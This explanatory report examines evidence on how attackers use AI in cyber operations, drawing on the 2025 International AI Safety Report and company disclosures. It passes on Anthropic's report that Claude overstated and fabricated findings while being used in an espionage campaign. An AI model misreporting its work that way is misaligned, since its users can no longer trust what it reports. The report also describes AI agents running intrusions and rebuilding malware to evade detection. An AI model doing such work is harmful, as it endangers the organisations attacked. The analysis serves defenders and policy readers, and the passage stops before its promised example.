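# Evidence on how threat actors use AI in cyber operations

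## What did the 2025 International AI Safety Report know about attackers' use of AI?

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts cyberattacks. Some are criminals seeking money, such as gangs that use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Others are state-linked, meaning investigators believe they work for a government or have its backing. Both kinds can use the same chatbots and coding assistants as everyone else, and governments and researchers want to know how much these tools help attackers. This is hard for outsiders to judge because the company that runs the model usually holds the record of an attacker's exchange with a chatbot. Most public evidence therefore comes from disclosures by companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic of malicious activity they found, mostly misuse of their own models.

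The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann, Daniel Privitera and colleagues ("the Report"), aims to give governments a common account of what researchers know about the risks of AI, including attackers' use of it. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to support such a document. Britain commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to deliver it, according to the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The UK AI Safety Institute housed the secretariat. Mindermann was scientific lead and Privitera lead writer, and 96 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the full edition on 29 January 2025. The UN's climate change reports inspired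 it, according to the UK government's press release *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025). A second edition, announced in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), followed in February 2026.

The Report synthesises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Because the field moves fast, they did not require peer review but looked for other signs of quality, such as a clear account of a study's methods and a critical discussion of its limits. In the reference list, an asterisk marks items published by for-profit AI companies and preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. If only companies have published anything about how attackers use AI, a synthesis can either repeat what they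 say or leave the subject out.

### Capability, use, uplift and impact

A cyberattack usually has several stages, together called the attack chain. In the typical chain that Bengio and colleagues describe, the attacker first studies the target for weak points. The attacker may then get in through a phishing campaign, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving up access. Once inside, the attacker obtains wider privileges, moves through the network, and finally steals data or releases ransomware. AI could help at one of these stages and be useless at another.

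Evidence about AI and attacks also differs in how much it shows. Suppose a criminal with poor English wants to get into a hospital's network by emailing its staff a fake notice. A researcher who asks a model for such a notice and gets a fluent one has shown capability, but not that any criminal has used a model this way. If the company running the model finds drafts of the notice in the criminal's account, it has evidence of use.

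Uplift is the further claim that the model let the criminal do more than would otherwise have been possible. Supporting it requires comparing the result with what the criminal could have managed using a translation program, an old template or a bilingual friend, because the model may only have saved an hour. Impact is the claim that hospitals suffer more break-ins, or worse ones, because criminals have AI. Even a much better email has no impact if the hospital's filter stops it. Evidence for one of these claims therefore doesn't establish the next, and showing uplift or impact takes data that a chat log doesn't contain, such as a comparison or a count of attacks over time.

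The Report includes a diagram of similar stages for another risk, the manipulation of public opinion, running from an intent to manipulate to an effect on society. It notes in the caption that evidence is strong that AI can generate the content but sparse at the later stages. It attributes the sparseness to gaps in research and does not treat it as proof that such campaigns fail. The section on cyber offence has no such diagram, and its only chart plots scores on tests of hacking skill.

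### What section 2.1.3 rests on

The report's section on cyber offence (2.1.3) is about seven pages long and mostly concerns what AI systems can do, for which there was plenty of evidence at the time. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that found, exploited and fixed flaws in real open-source software without human help. On tests connected with the competition, OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 detected 79% of vulnerabilities, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 10% in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 17.5% in June. Google's Big Sleep system helped to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the finders used the discovery to repair it.

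According to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, models in late 2024 could not, without guidance, solve exercises that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes, and no published system had broken into a real network on its own. The report also notes that test scores can be inflated, since models may have seen the exercises, or tutorials for them, during training. Scores can also be too low, because scoring usually ignores near misses that a human operator could easily finish.

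The report gives much less evidence of use. It states in its opening key points that attackers "are beginning to use general-purpose AI for offensive cyber operations" and describes the risk as "growing but currently limited". General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Two sentences in the body of the section support these statements.

The first comes in a passage on ransomware. Bengio and colleagues cite the British Library's review of the attack on its own systems for the point that attackers survey a network and break in by hand before the malware spreads by itself. They call this entry phase technically challenging and prone to failure, and add that state-linked attackers are exploring AI to speed the process up. The second sentence lists what such groups have "reportedly" used AI for:

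- translating technical papers
- analysing publicly disclosed vulnerabilities
- researching public protocols, for instance in satellite communications
- getting help with scripts, meaning short programs
- troubleshooting errors
- developing ways for malware and intrusions to escape detection

The Report cites references 351 and 352 for the first sentence and only 351 for the list. Reference 351 is Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, a blog post from February 2024, and 352 is OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations*, from October 2024. Both carry the asterisk. The section adds 25 entries to the Report's reference list, numbers 348 to 372. Two of them support the statement that real attackers have used AI, and fourteen (353 to 366) cover what AI systems can do in competitions, benchmarks and research prototypes, or how to test that.

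Those two are also not fully independent, because both rely on misuse of OpenAI's models. Microsoft did its research with OpenAI. Its analysts collected activity from threat actors' known infrastructure and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for matching misuse of its own platform. The October publication also concerns OpenAI's models. In effect, all the evidence on use in section 2.1.3 comes from one AI developer's customers. It is still good evidence that some state-linked groups tried these tools, but it can't show how common the practice was, or what attackers did with other companies' models or with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used.

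The Report's list differs slightly from its source, a Microsoft blog post. Microsoft described one Iranian group as "attempting" to get help with code to evade detection, but the Report lists this among the things that groups have used AI for. The list also leaves out phishing and similar deception, which Microsoft recorded for three of the five groups it profiled. A reader of the Report could easily think that attackers' use of AI was somewhat more technical, and somewhat more successful, than Microsoft described.

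The bigger omission is what both companies had said about uplift and impact. Microsoft wrote that the research had "not identified significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). OpenAI had seen no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create substantially new malware. Section 2.1.3 includes neither statement. Both would have been useful there because they bear directly on the word "limited", for which the key points give no source, but they would have needed careful handling because each covers only what the company could see.

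In Section 2.1.3, Bengio and colleagues claim in general terms that AI can provide uplift by reducing the knowledge and expertise that individual steps of the attack chain require. They argue that a tool that automates or assists with a step leaves less for an expert to do. That's plausible, and the test results make it more so. But the paragraph's only two citations, to the DARPA competition and a Google research project, support the qualification that experts must still contribute a good deal of their own knowledge before the systems work well. For the uplift itself, they cite no study that compares attackers with and without AI.

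The 2025 International AI Safety Report argues that AI is likely to favour attackers only if it automates tasks needed for attack and not the corresponding defences, or if adversaries get the best systems while some defenders do not. Its examples of defenders who might fall behind are hospitals with tight budgets and old, mixed networks, and electricity substations, where strict rules slow the adoption of new technology. This argument is about what could happen, and that section of the report gives no figures for the number or severity of attacks before and after the new tools arrived.

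### Which gaps the Report named

The Report does not list scarce data on attackers' behaviour among its evidence gaps. Section 2.1.3 names two main gaps. The first is comprehensive capability assessment, which calls for more empirical studies of how AI performs across complex, real-world attack chains, including specialised settings such as replicas of industrial plant, with human performance as a baseline. The second is collaboration between humans and AI in attacks, where the Report calls for research into how attackers "could leverage AI alongside human expertise". The second gap is closer to the question of how attackers use AI, but studies of what people could do with AI help would be experiments, which don't require observing real attackers.

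The 2025 International AI Safety Report comes closest to addressing attackers' actual use of AI in a passage on hardware. It describes how attackers might hide threats inside devices and how the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, then states that there is "no public evidence" of AI automating and escalating such threats in working systems. This statement covers only that kind of attack, and the report does not discuss whether anyone would be in a position to see such evidence if it existed.

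The executive summary is no more explicit. On cyber offence, Bengio and colleagues repeat that state-linked actors are exploring AI to survey targets, and say it remains unclear whether rising capability will shift the balance between attackers and defenders. They flag missing real-world evidence for the three other malicious uses in the same list: reliable statistics are lacking on how often fake content is used to harm individuals, evidence on how prevalent and effective efforts to manipulate public opinion are "remains limited", and much of the relevant research on biological and chemical attacks is classified. They include no such caveat for cyber offence, though the sourcing suggests that the problem was at least as bad there. They also describe an information gap between AI companies and everyone else, but they discuss only what companies know about their own systems, not what they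 know about the people misusing them.

Bengio added a Chair's note about early test results from OpenAI's o3 model after the writing had ended. In it, he connects progress in programming with the risk of cyberattacks and says that there was no evidence yet about o3's real-world effects. That statement applies only to o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, and the note adds nothing about attackers' use of the models already available.

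### The interim report of May 2024

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, devoted about a page to cyber offence. It mainly found "no substantial evidence yet" that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks in a way that might tip the balance towards attackers. This finding was about what AI could do, not whether attackers were using it. In the studies behind it, models hacked a highly insecure website but failed at multi-step tasks that required longer planning.

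The interim report's section on cyber offence gave no evidence of attackers using AI. None of the 19 references it added (numbers 385 to 403) is a company's disclosure of such use, even though Microsoft had published its post three months earlier. The sentence on attackers "beginning to use" AI was therefore new in January 2025, but it does not necessarily mean that attackers had changed their behaviour in between. Most of the activity behind the list of tasks was already public when the interim report came out, but it was first cited in the January 2025 report.

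The interim report's section on fake content contains one number that looks like evidence of impact. Bengio and colleagues cited the security company Darktrace for a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" (attempts to deceive people into giving up access or information) across a sample of email accounts in January and February 2023. They added that people thought the rise corresponded to the spread of ChatGPT. In terms of the hospital example, this is a count of suspicious emails arriving, without information about who wrote them or how. The only link between the emails and AI is that the rise coincided with ChatGPT's spread.

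## What have OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic disclosed?

A company that runs an AI model can often see who asked for an email and why, but not what happens to the email afterwards. Darktrace has roughly the opposite problem. Because of the companies' limited view, the disclosures that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have published since February 2024 cover how attackers used AI in much more detail than what happened to the victims. The companies' view of uplift has also changed. Until the middle of 2025 they mostly described attackers doing familiar work faster. Since then Anthropic has described people running attacks that it thinks they couldn't have run without AI, and Google has described an attack that nobody was directing.

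### February 2024 to mid-2025: familiar work, done faster

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed activity by five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and ties to military intelligence, had asked about satellite communications and radar. OpenAI closed the accounts. It judged that GPT-4 gave attackers only small gains over public tools that don't use AI.

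In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year. Many were influence campaigns (covert attempts to sway public opinion) rather than intrusions. In one intrusion case, a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter used ChatGPT for research and scripting, and also tried to phish OpenAI's staff but failed. CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group known for attacking water utilities' control equipment, asked ChatGPT about industrial devices. OpenAI judged that CyberAv3ngers got little from the model that it couldn't have found elsewhere.

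Google reached a similar conclusion in January 2025 about users of Gemini, its AI model. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* concluded that government-backed groups were gaining productivity but not yet developing novel capabilities. Google had searched Gemini's users for known groups and found some from more than 20 countries, with Iranian groups the heaviest users. The groups researched targets and published vulnerabilities, translated text, and asked for help with code and phishing messages. Russian groups barely appeared, which might mean that they used little AI or that they avoided American platforms.

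OpenAI's February 2025 report also described accounts, tentatively tied to North Korean groups, that were used to research cryptocurrency and debug code. In the process, the users exposed malware that security vendors didn't yet know about, and OpenAI passed it on. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described people using ChatGPT to prepare what may have been fraudulent applications for remote technical jobs. OpenAI couldn't determine where they were, but their behaviour matched schemes that others had publicly attributed to North Korea. The same report covered Chinese state-affiliated groups and a Russian-speaking group that developed Windows malware with ChatGPT's help. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*, the Russian speakers made small, gradual improvements, which again looks more like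 ChatGPT assisting them than giving them a new capability.

### August to November 2025: agents and AI-dependent malware

Anthropic's report of August 2025 broke with this pattern. In its main case, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program in which a model writes and runs code, then uses the results to choose the next step. The criminal used it to survey targets, get into networks, sort the stolen data and work out how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

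Another case in that report concerned a person, apparently in Britain, who sold ransomware for between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller depended on Claude and could not have built or repaired the core parts without it. The chats are decent evidence for this claim of uplift because they show what the seller didn't understand. They don't show that buyers could do anything new, as criminals had been selling each other ready-made ransomware for years.

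OpenAI's cases that autumn were more conventional. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. The users wrote in Chinese, were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and wanted help with phishing and scripts. At least one email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which is stronger evidence of a link to a real attack than a chat log alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the October report in which this case first appeared, also noted that attackers increasingly seemed to use several companies' models; if so, each company sees only part of their activity.

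On 5 November 2025, Google announced a "new operational phase". According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), attackers were now "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". This malware queries a model while running and uses the answers to decide what to do or to rewrite its own code. In a shorter announcement the same day, Google (2025) wrote that attackers were "experimenting" with such operations.

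The cases fit the milder wording at least as well. Google described a handful of malware families, some unfinished, and did not think one of them, PromptFlux, could yet compromise a victim. PromptSteal, which got its commands from an open-weight model, was further along. A group linked to Russian military intelligence had used it against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had described the same malware that July, so Google isn't the only source for this case.

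### February to May 2026: a zero-day exploit

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered the last quarter of 2025 and returned to describing AI as a productivity aid for attackers, who were saving time in studying targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In the same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) stressed that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. The full version, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes cases including a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia and a Russia-linked content farm.

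OpenAI's later publications in 2026 had even less to do with hacking. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, covered comments about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, on Russian and Iranian campaigns, in October. Google and Anthropic gave fuller accounts of intrusions in 2026.

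In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes prominent criminals working together on a mass attack against a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. Their exploit bypassed the second step of logging in, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google alerted the vendor and wrote in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

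Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, and it inferred AI's role from the code. The script had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and a severity score that appeared to be made up. Google concluded from this with "high confidence" that a model had helped to find the flaw and to write code to exploit it. The claim that a model helped find the flaw seems less secure, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the script. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which language models are better at noticing than conventional scanning tools are. That makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't rule out discovery by a person.

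The state-linked cases in the May edition were less dramatic:

- The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google thought the resulting collection would be impractical to manage without AI.
- A suspected China-linked actor deployed agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.
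- Russia-linked attackers used AI to pad malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations with harmless-looking code. One program contained 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

Even so, Google found that attackers most often used language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

### September 2026: Google and Anthropic, two days apart

Google's next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", came out on 8 September. In its main case, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a coding chatbot and written instructions to build a credential-stealing operation inside them. Planning, building and running it took less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, the AI agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed their own errors, and the operation compromised thousands of other parties' credentials. Google's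 researchers thought the speed and independence were significant, not the techniques, which already existed. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) attributes the operation to TeamPCP, a group known for tampering with open-source software, while CyberInsider names no group.

The state-linked groups in this edition mostly used AI as their predecessors did in 2024. A Chinese group that Google calls Basin Castle used it to profile targets, write deceptive messages in local languages and develop malware. Calanque Ion, an Iranian group also known as APT42, used it to look for email addresses and translate lures. SecurityWeek also reports that a North Korean group used AI throughout its cryptocurrency thefts. Google saw another China-linked group try to build an agent that would study a target and choose its own next step, but did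 not see the agent in use.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, went further than these cases, saying in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that it was now fair to assume that every attacker makes some use of AI and has benefited from it. This is a sensible working assumption for defenders, but it isn't much use as a measurement because no company can see all threat actors.

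Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its hacking cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic chose the report's cases as the most notable and novel, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

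Anthropic has reported on a Russian espionage actor it calls GTG-20006. It considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006's targets included ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and the actor was particularly interested in military drones.

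Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations as targets, including some that appear only in the actor's plans or reconnaissance. The confirmed losses include mail records from at least eight organisations, one of them a national prosecutor's office. The actor also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

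The actor used AI at every stage of this attack chain, including to build target lists, set up phishing operations, run commands inside victims' networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to detect the actor's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. People still chose each target and refined the instructions. Anthropic argues that this reverses an old advantage, because defenders used to set spies back by learning to detect their tools, and spies can now replace those tools with little effort.

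Midnight Blizzard is an awkward example of uplift, though, because a group like that could already run a campaign against ministries and embassies. The US government blames the same intelligence service for the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020, which reached several federal agencies before coding agents existed. AI seems to have changed the pace of the work and the amount of labour it takes. Anthropic writes that attackers can now outrun defenders' detections, but qualifies this with "at least in theory".

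Anthropic believes that a single French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist took donor and membership records, then built a search engine that let anyone look up people associated with the targeted movement. The hacktivist also used Claude to develop an exploit, which worked on at least four victims' sites, for a previously undocumented flaw in common website software.

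Anthropic reports on two other groups whose work would once have suggested a large team. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations and kept agents searching for previously unknown flaws around the clock. The group found several in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

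Anthropic concludes from such cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals, and that the way of working it documented in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". Anthropic did not measure the harm without AI, but relied on an investigator's estimate of what the same people would have managed a year earlier. The estimate is informed and, for a lone hacktivist, fairly convincing. Anthropic also notes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, and that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

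### November 2026: an attack that nobody was directing

On 16 November Google published another *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. Investigators had found an exposed server with a system they call exploit_agent. It monitors security updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update fixes, writes an exploit and launches it against computers that haven't yet been updated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the server also held victims' data, mostly from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google attributes the operation to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but doesn't name a group or state. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that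 Google also didn't disclose how many organisations the system had breached.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) contrasts exploit_agent with Google's statement two months earlier that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. The change is real but narrower than it sounds, because the September statement, as CyberInsider reported it, was about systems that find and exploit zero-days, while exploit_agent works on flaws that vendors have already repaired. Hultquist made a similar point in November, saying that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale.

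Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, Otto reports. These figures are limited evidence of AI's impact because they include all exploited zero-days, whether or not AI was involved, and August is a single month.

### Which claims have more than one source

| Company | Date | Data source | Strongest claim |
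|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Feb 2024 | Known attackers' infrastructure, matched with OpenAI accounts | Five state-linked groups tried AI, for small gains |
| Google | Jan 2025 | Known groups' use of Gemini | Faster work, no novel capabilities |
| Anthropic | Aug 2025 | Claude accounts | A ransomware seller depended on AI |
| OpenAI | Oct 2025 | ChatGPT accounts, public reports on the same groups | AI supported phishing and scripting |
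| Google | Nov 2025 | Malware samples, Gemini accounts | Malware in live use queries a model |
| Google | May 2026 | Incident response, Gemini, own research | Criminals developed a zero-day exploit with AI |
| Google, via CyberInsider | Sept 2026 | Incident response, tracking of attackers, platform defences | Agents ran a mass credential theft in under six hours |
| Anthropic | Sept 2026 | Claude accounts | Individuals run campaigns that once took teams |
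| Google, via Otto | Nov 2026 | Exposed attacker server | AI ran a whole attack with no human involved |

The evidence is strongest for everyday uses of AI. All four companies, each with different customers, have reported attackers using it for research, deceptive messages and code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each found signs of North Korean job fraud on their own platforms.

The use of agents in live intrusions also has two good sources. Anthropic saw it in its users' accounts, and Google saw it in victims' networks and on attackers' servers. Both came across the same open-source framework for security testing. They differ on how independent the agents are. Anthropic described an attack system in September that tested and exploited live websites without supervision, so Google's "first" in November is best read as the first that Google had seen. The difference depends largely on whether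 an attack counts as autonomous when a person has picked the target.

Google's and Anthropic's disclosures about unknown flaws overlap only partly. In its May case, Google inferred AI use from the style of a script that criminals may never have used. The hacktivist's exploit is less well known but arguably better evidence, because Anthropic could see the person developing it with Claude and it then worked on real sites. Of the four companies, Google has reported the most on malware that queries a model while it runs, although the security firm ESET first identified one example, an Android program that Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed in May.

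Other claims rest on one company's evidence. Only Anthropic has argued that a particular criminal couldn't have built working malware without AI, and so far only Google has reported finding exploit_agent. Microsoft's reporting supports part of Anthropic's account of the Russian espionage campaign. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report, under the name CaptiveCrunch, on a method of theft and malware delivery that Anthropic also saw GTG-20006 use. Anthropic cites the report for the method, but the evidence for how much of the campaign AI carried out is Anthropic's own record of the accounts.

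## How much can company disclosures show?

Readers can at least compare Anthropic's account of the Russian campaign with Microsoft's. An earlier Anthropic disclosure had little outside support when it came out, and security researchers were arguing about it within days. That report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says that a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, and confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

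Most of the argument has been about two further claims. Anthropic wrote that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical operations" on its own. It also judged with "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, according to a statement quoted by The Stack, a technology news site.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings during the attack and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The same errors make it harder to reconstruct the attack from Claude's logs, because an entry recording a successful break-in may be false. Anthropic says it validated the few intrusions it counts, but doesn't explain how.

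News coverage of the disclosure got even a basic number wrong. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number it targeted.

### Where the 80 to 90% comes from

Anthropic bases the figure on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". It gives no formula and doesn't define a unit of work. At its peak, the attackers' system sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is far too fast for a person. That's good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show whether the automated share of the work was 60%, 80% or 95%.

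AI's share of the work in an attack depends heavily on how it is measured. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. AI's share of the time in these examples is between 86% and 99%, and its share of the commands would be close to 100%. But people made the decisions at four to six critical points per campaign, according to an Anthropic estimate quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

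All of these measures leave out the work of building the system. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. Klein also estimated that without the system, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. His estimate is more useful than the percentage because it addresses uplift, but it is still only one expert's view. Ars Technica asked whether the attackers would have got into more of their targets with conventional methods, and nothing in Anthropic's account answers that. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attack but complained that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which could have been done with standard tools.

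The figure seems best read as a rough statement that AI did most of the hands-on work after people had built the system and picked the targets, so it shouldn't appear in a chart as a measurement.

### Missing indicators and an unexplained attribution

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this: technical traces, such as file fingerprints or server addresses, that let others check whether the same attacker reached their systems. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report therefore contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections".

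Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to give them to the general public. There are decent reasons to withhold them, since published indicators show attackers what investigators have found, so attackers can change their servers, and some details could identify victims. But the public has to take the report on trust, because outsiders can't see whether any recipients checked the indicators or what they found.

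The report also gives no basis for its actor attribution, the judgement about who carried out the operation. Klein supplied some of it afterwards:

- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-linked actors.
- Its targets matched what Anthropic would expect China's Ministry of State Security to want.
- It mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

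The working hours are weak evidence of state backing, because a private company in China would keep them too. Overlapping infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't inspect it. Klein said Anthropic had more evidence that it couldn't share.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they might have wanted Washington to notice. The choice doesn't seem that odd, since OpenAI and Google had already found Chinese groups on their own platforms. But Anthropic has softened its description of the operation, from the work of a "Chinese state-sponsored group" in 2025 to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September 2026.

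The two sides mostly agree on the facts about the familiar tools. Anthropic wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing software and put their own development work into connecting it. Anthropic takes this as a warning because other groups could combine the same tools. Critics compare AI with older hacking toolkits that, according to Ars Technica, were useful without making attackers much more capable. An attacker who uses the same techniques on ten times as many victims is more dangerous, so the lack of new techniques doesn't settle the disagreement. But GTG-1002 got into only a few of its targets, which is weak evidence of that danger.

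When US senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm to the report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does have a stake in AI policy, but so did Meta, which had released open-weight models of its own. A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that Anthropic invented the attack, and an attack that used a closed model is an odd argument for restricting open ones.

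### What Anthropic has published since

The September 2026 report on the Russian campaign and other cases gives outsiders more to test. Anthropic names malware families and lists server addresses, web domains, Telegram group identifiers and other indicators for several of the hacking groups. A company that finds one of the listed addresses in its logs can investigate further.

The indicators can confirm that an operation existed and whom it reached, but they can't show how much of it AI did. An attacker's server looks the same from outside whether a person or a model sends the commands. Readers therefore can't use the indicators to check Anthropic's claim that agents did "nearly all of the work" in one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, much as they can't check the 80 to 90% figure.

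### The 832 banned accounts

A collection of notable cases can't show what is typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to providing statistics. This Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summaries, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, producing 13,873 observations.

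Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts, or 67.3%, used AI to write malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one system to others inside a victim's network.

These percentages cover only a subset of the accounts that Anthropic banned. The researchers chose these 832 because there was enough detail to map. Someone who spends weeks developing malware leaves far more detail than someone who has one phishing email translated. The 67.3% could therefore be well above the share among all malicious users, and it isn't the share of attackers, or of attacks, that involve AI-written malware.

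Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score allots up to 35 points to the threat the user poses, including intent and skill, up to 35 to how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 to actual or potential impact. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Removing that grade hardly changed the ranking, but the other components also rest on Anthropic's judgement. Guru and colleagues explain that they added the points so that an account could score highly without an identified victim, and that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

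The most striking result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but most of their supporting figures are shares of the sample.

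### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that the 832 accounts were all the malicious accounts Anthropic banned that year (they weren't) and that every ban was correct. If Anthropic caught half of all malicious accounts, there were 1,664 in total; if it caught one in twenty, there were 16,640. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because a company can't count the accounts it fails to notice. One attacker may also hold several accounts, so a count of accounts isn't a count of attackers.

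Better detection can also look like rising use. Suppose there are 2,000 malicious accounts in each half of a year, and a company catches 20% of them in the first half and 40% in the second. Its bans double from 400 to 800, although misuse hasn't changed.

The same thing can happen to the mix of accounts. In the example below, the company gets better only at spotting the riskier accounts, and that improvement alone reproduces the rise that Guru and colleagues reported.

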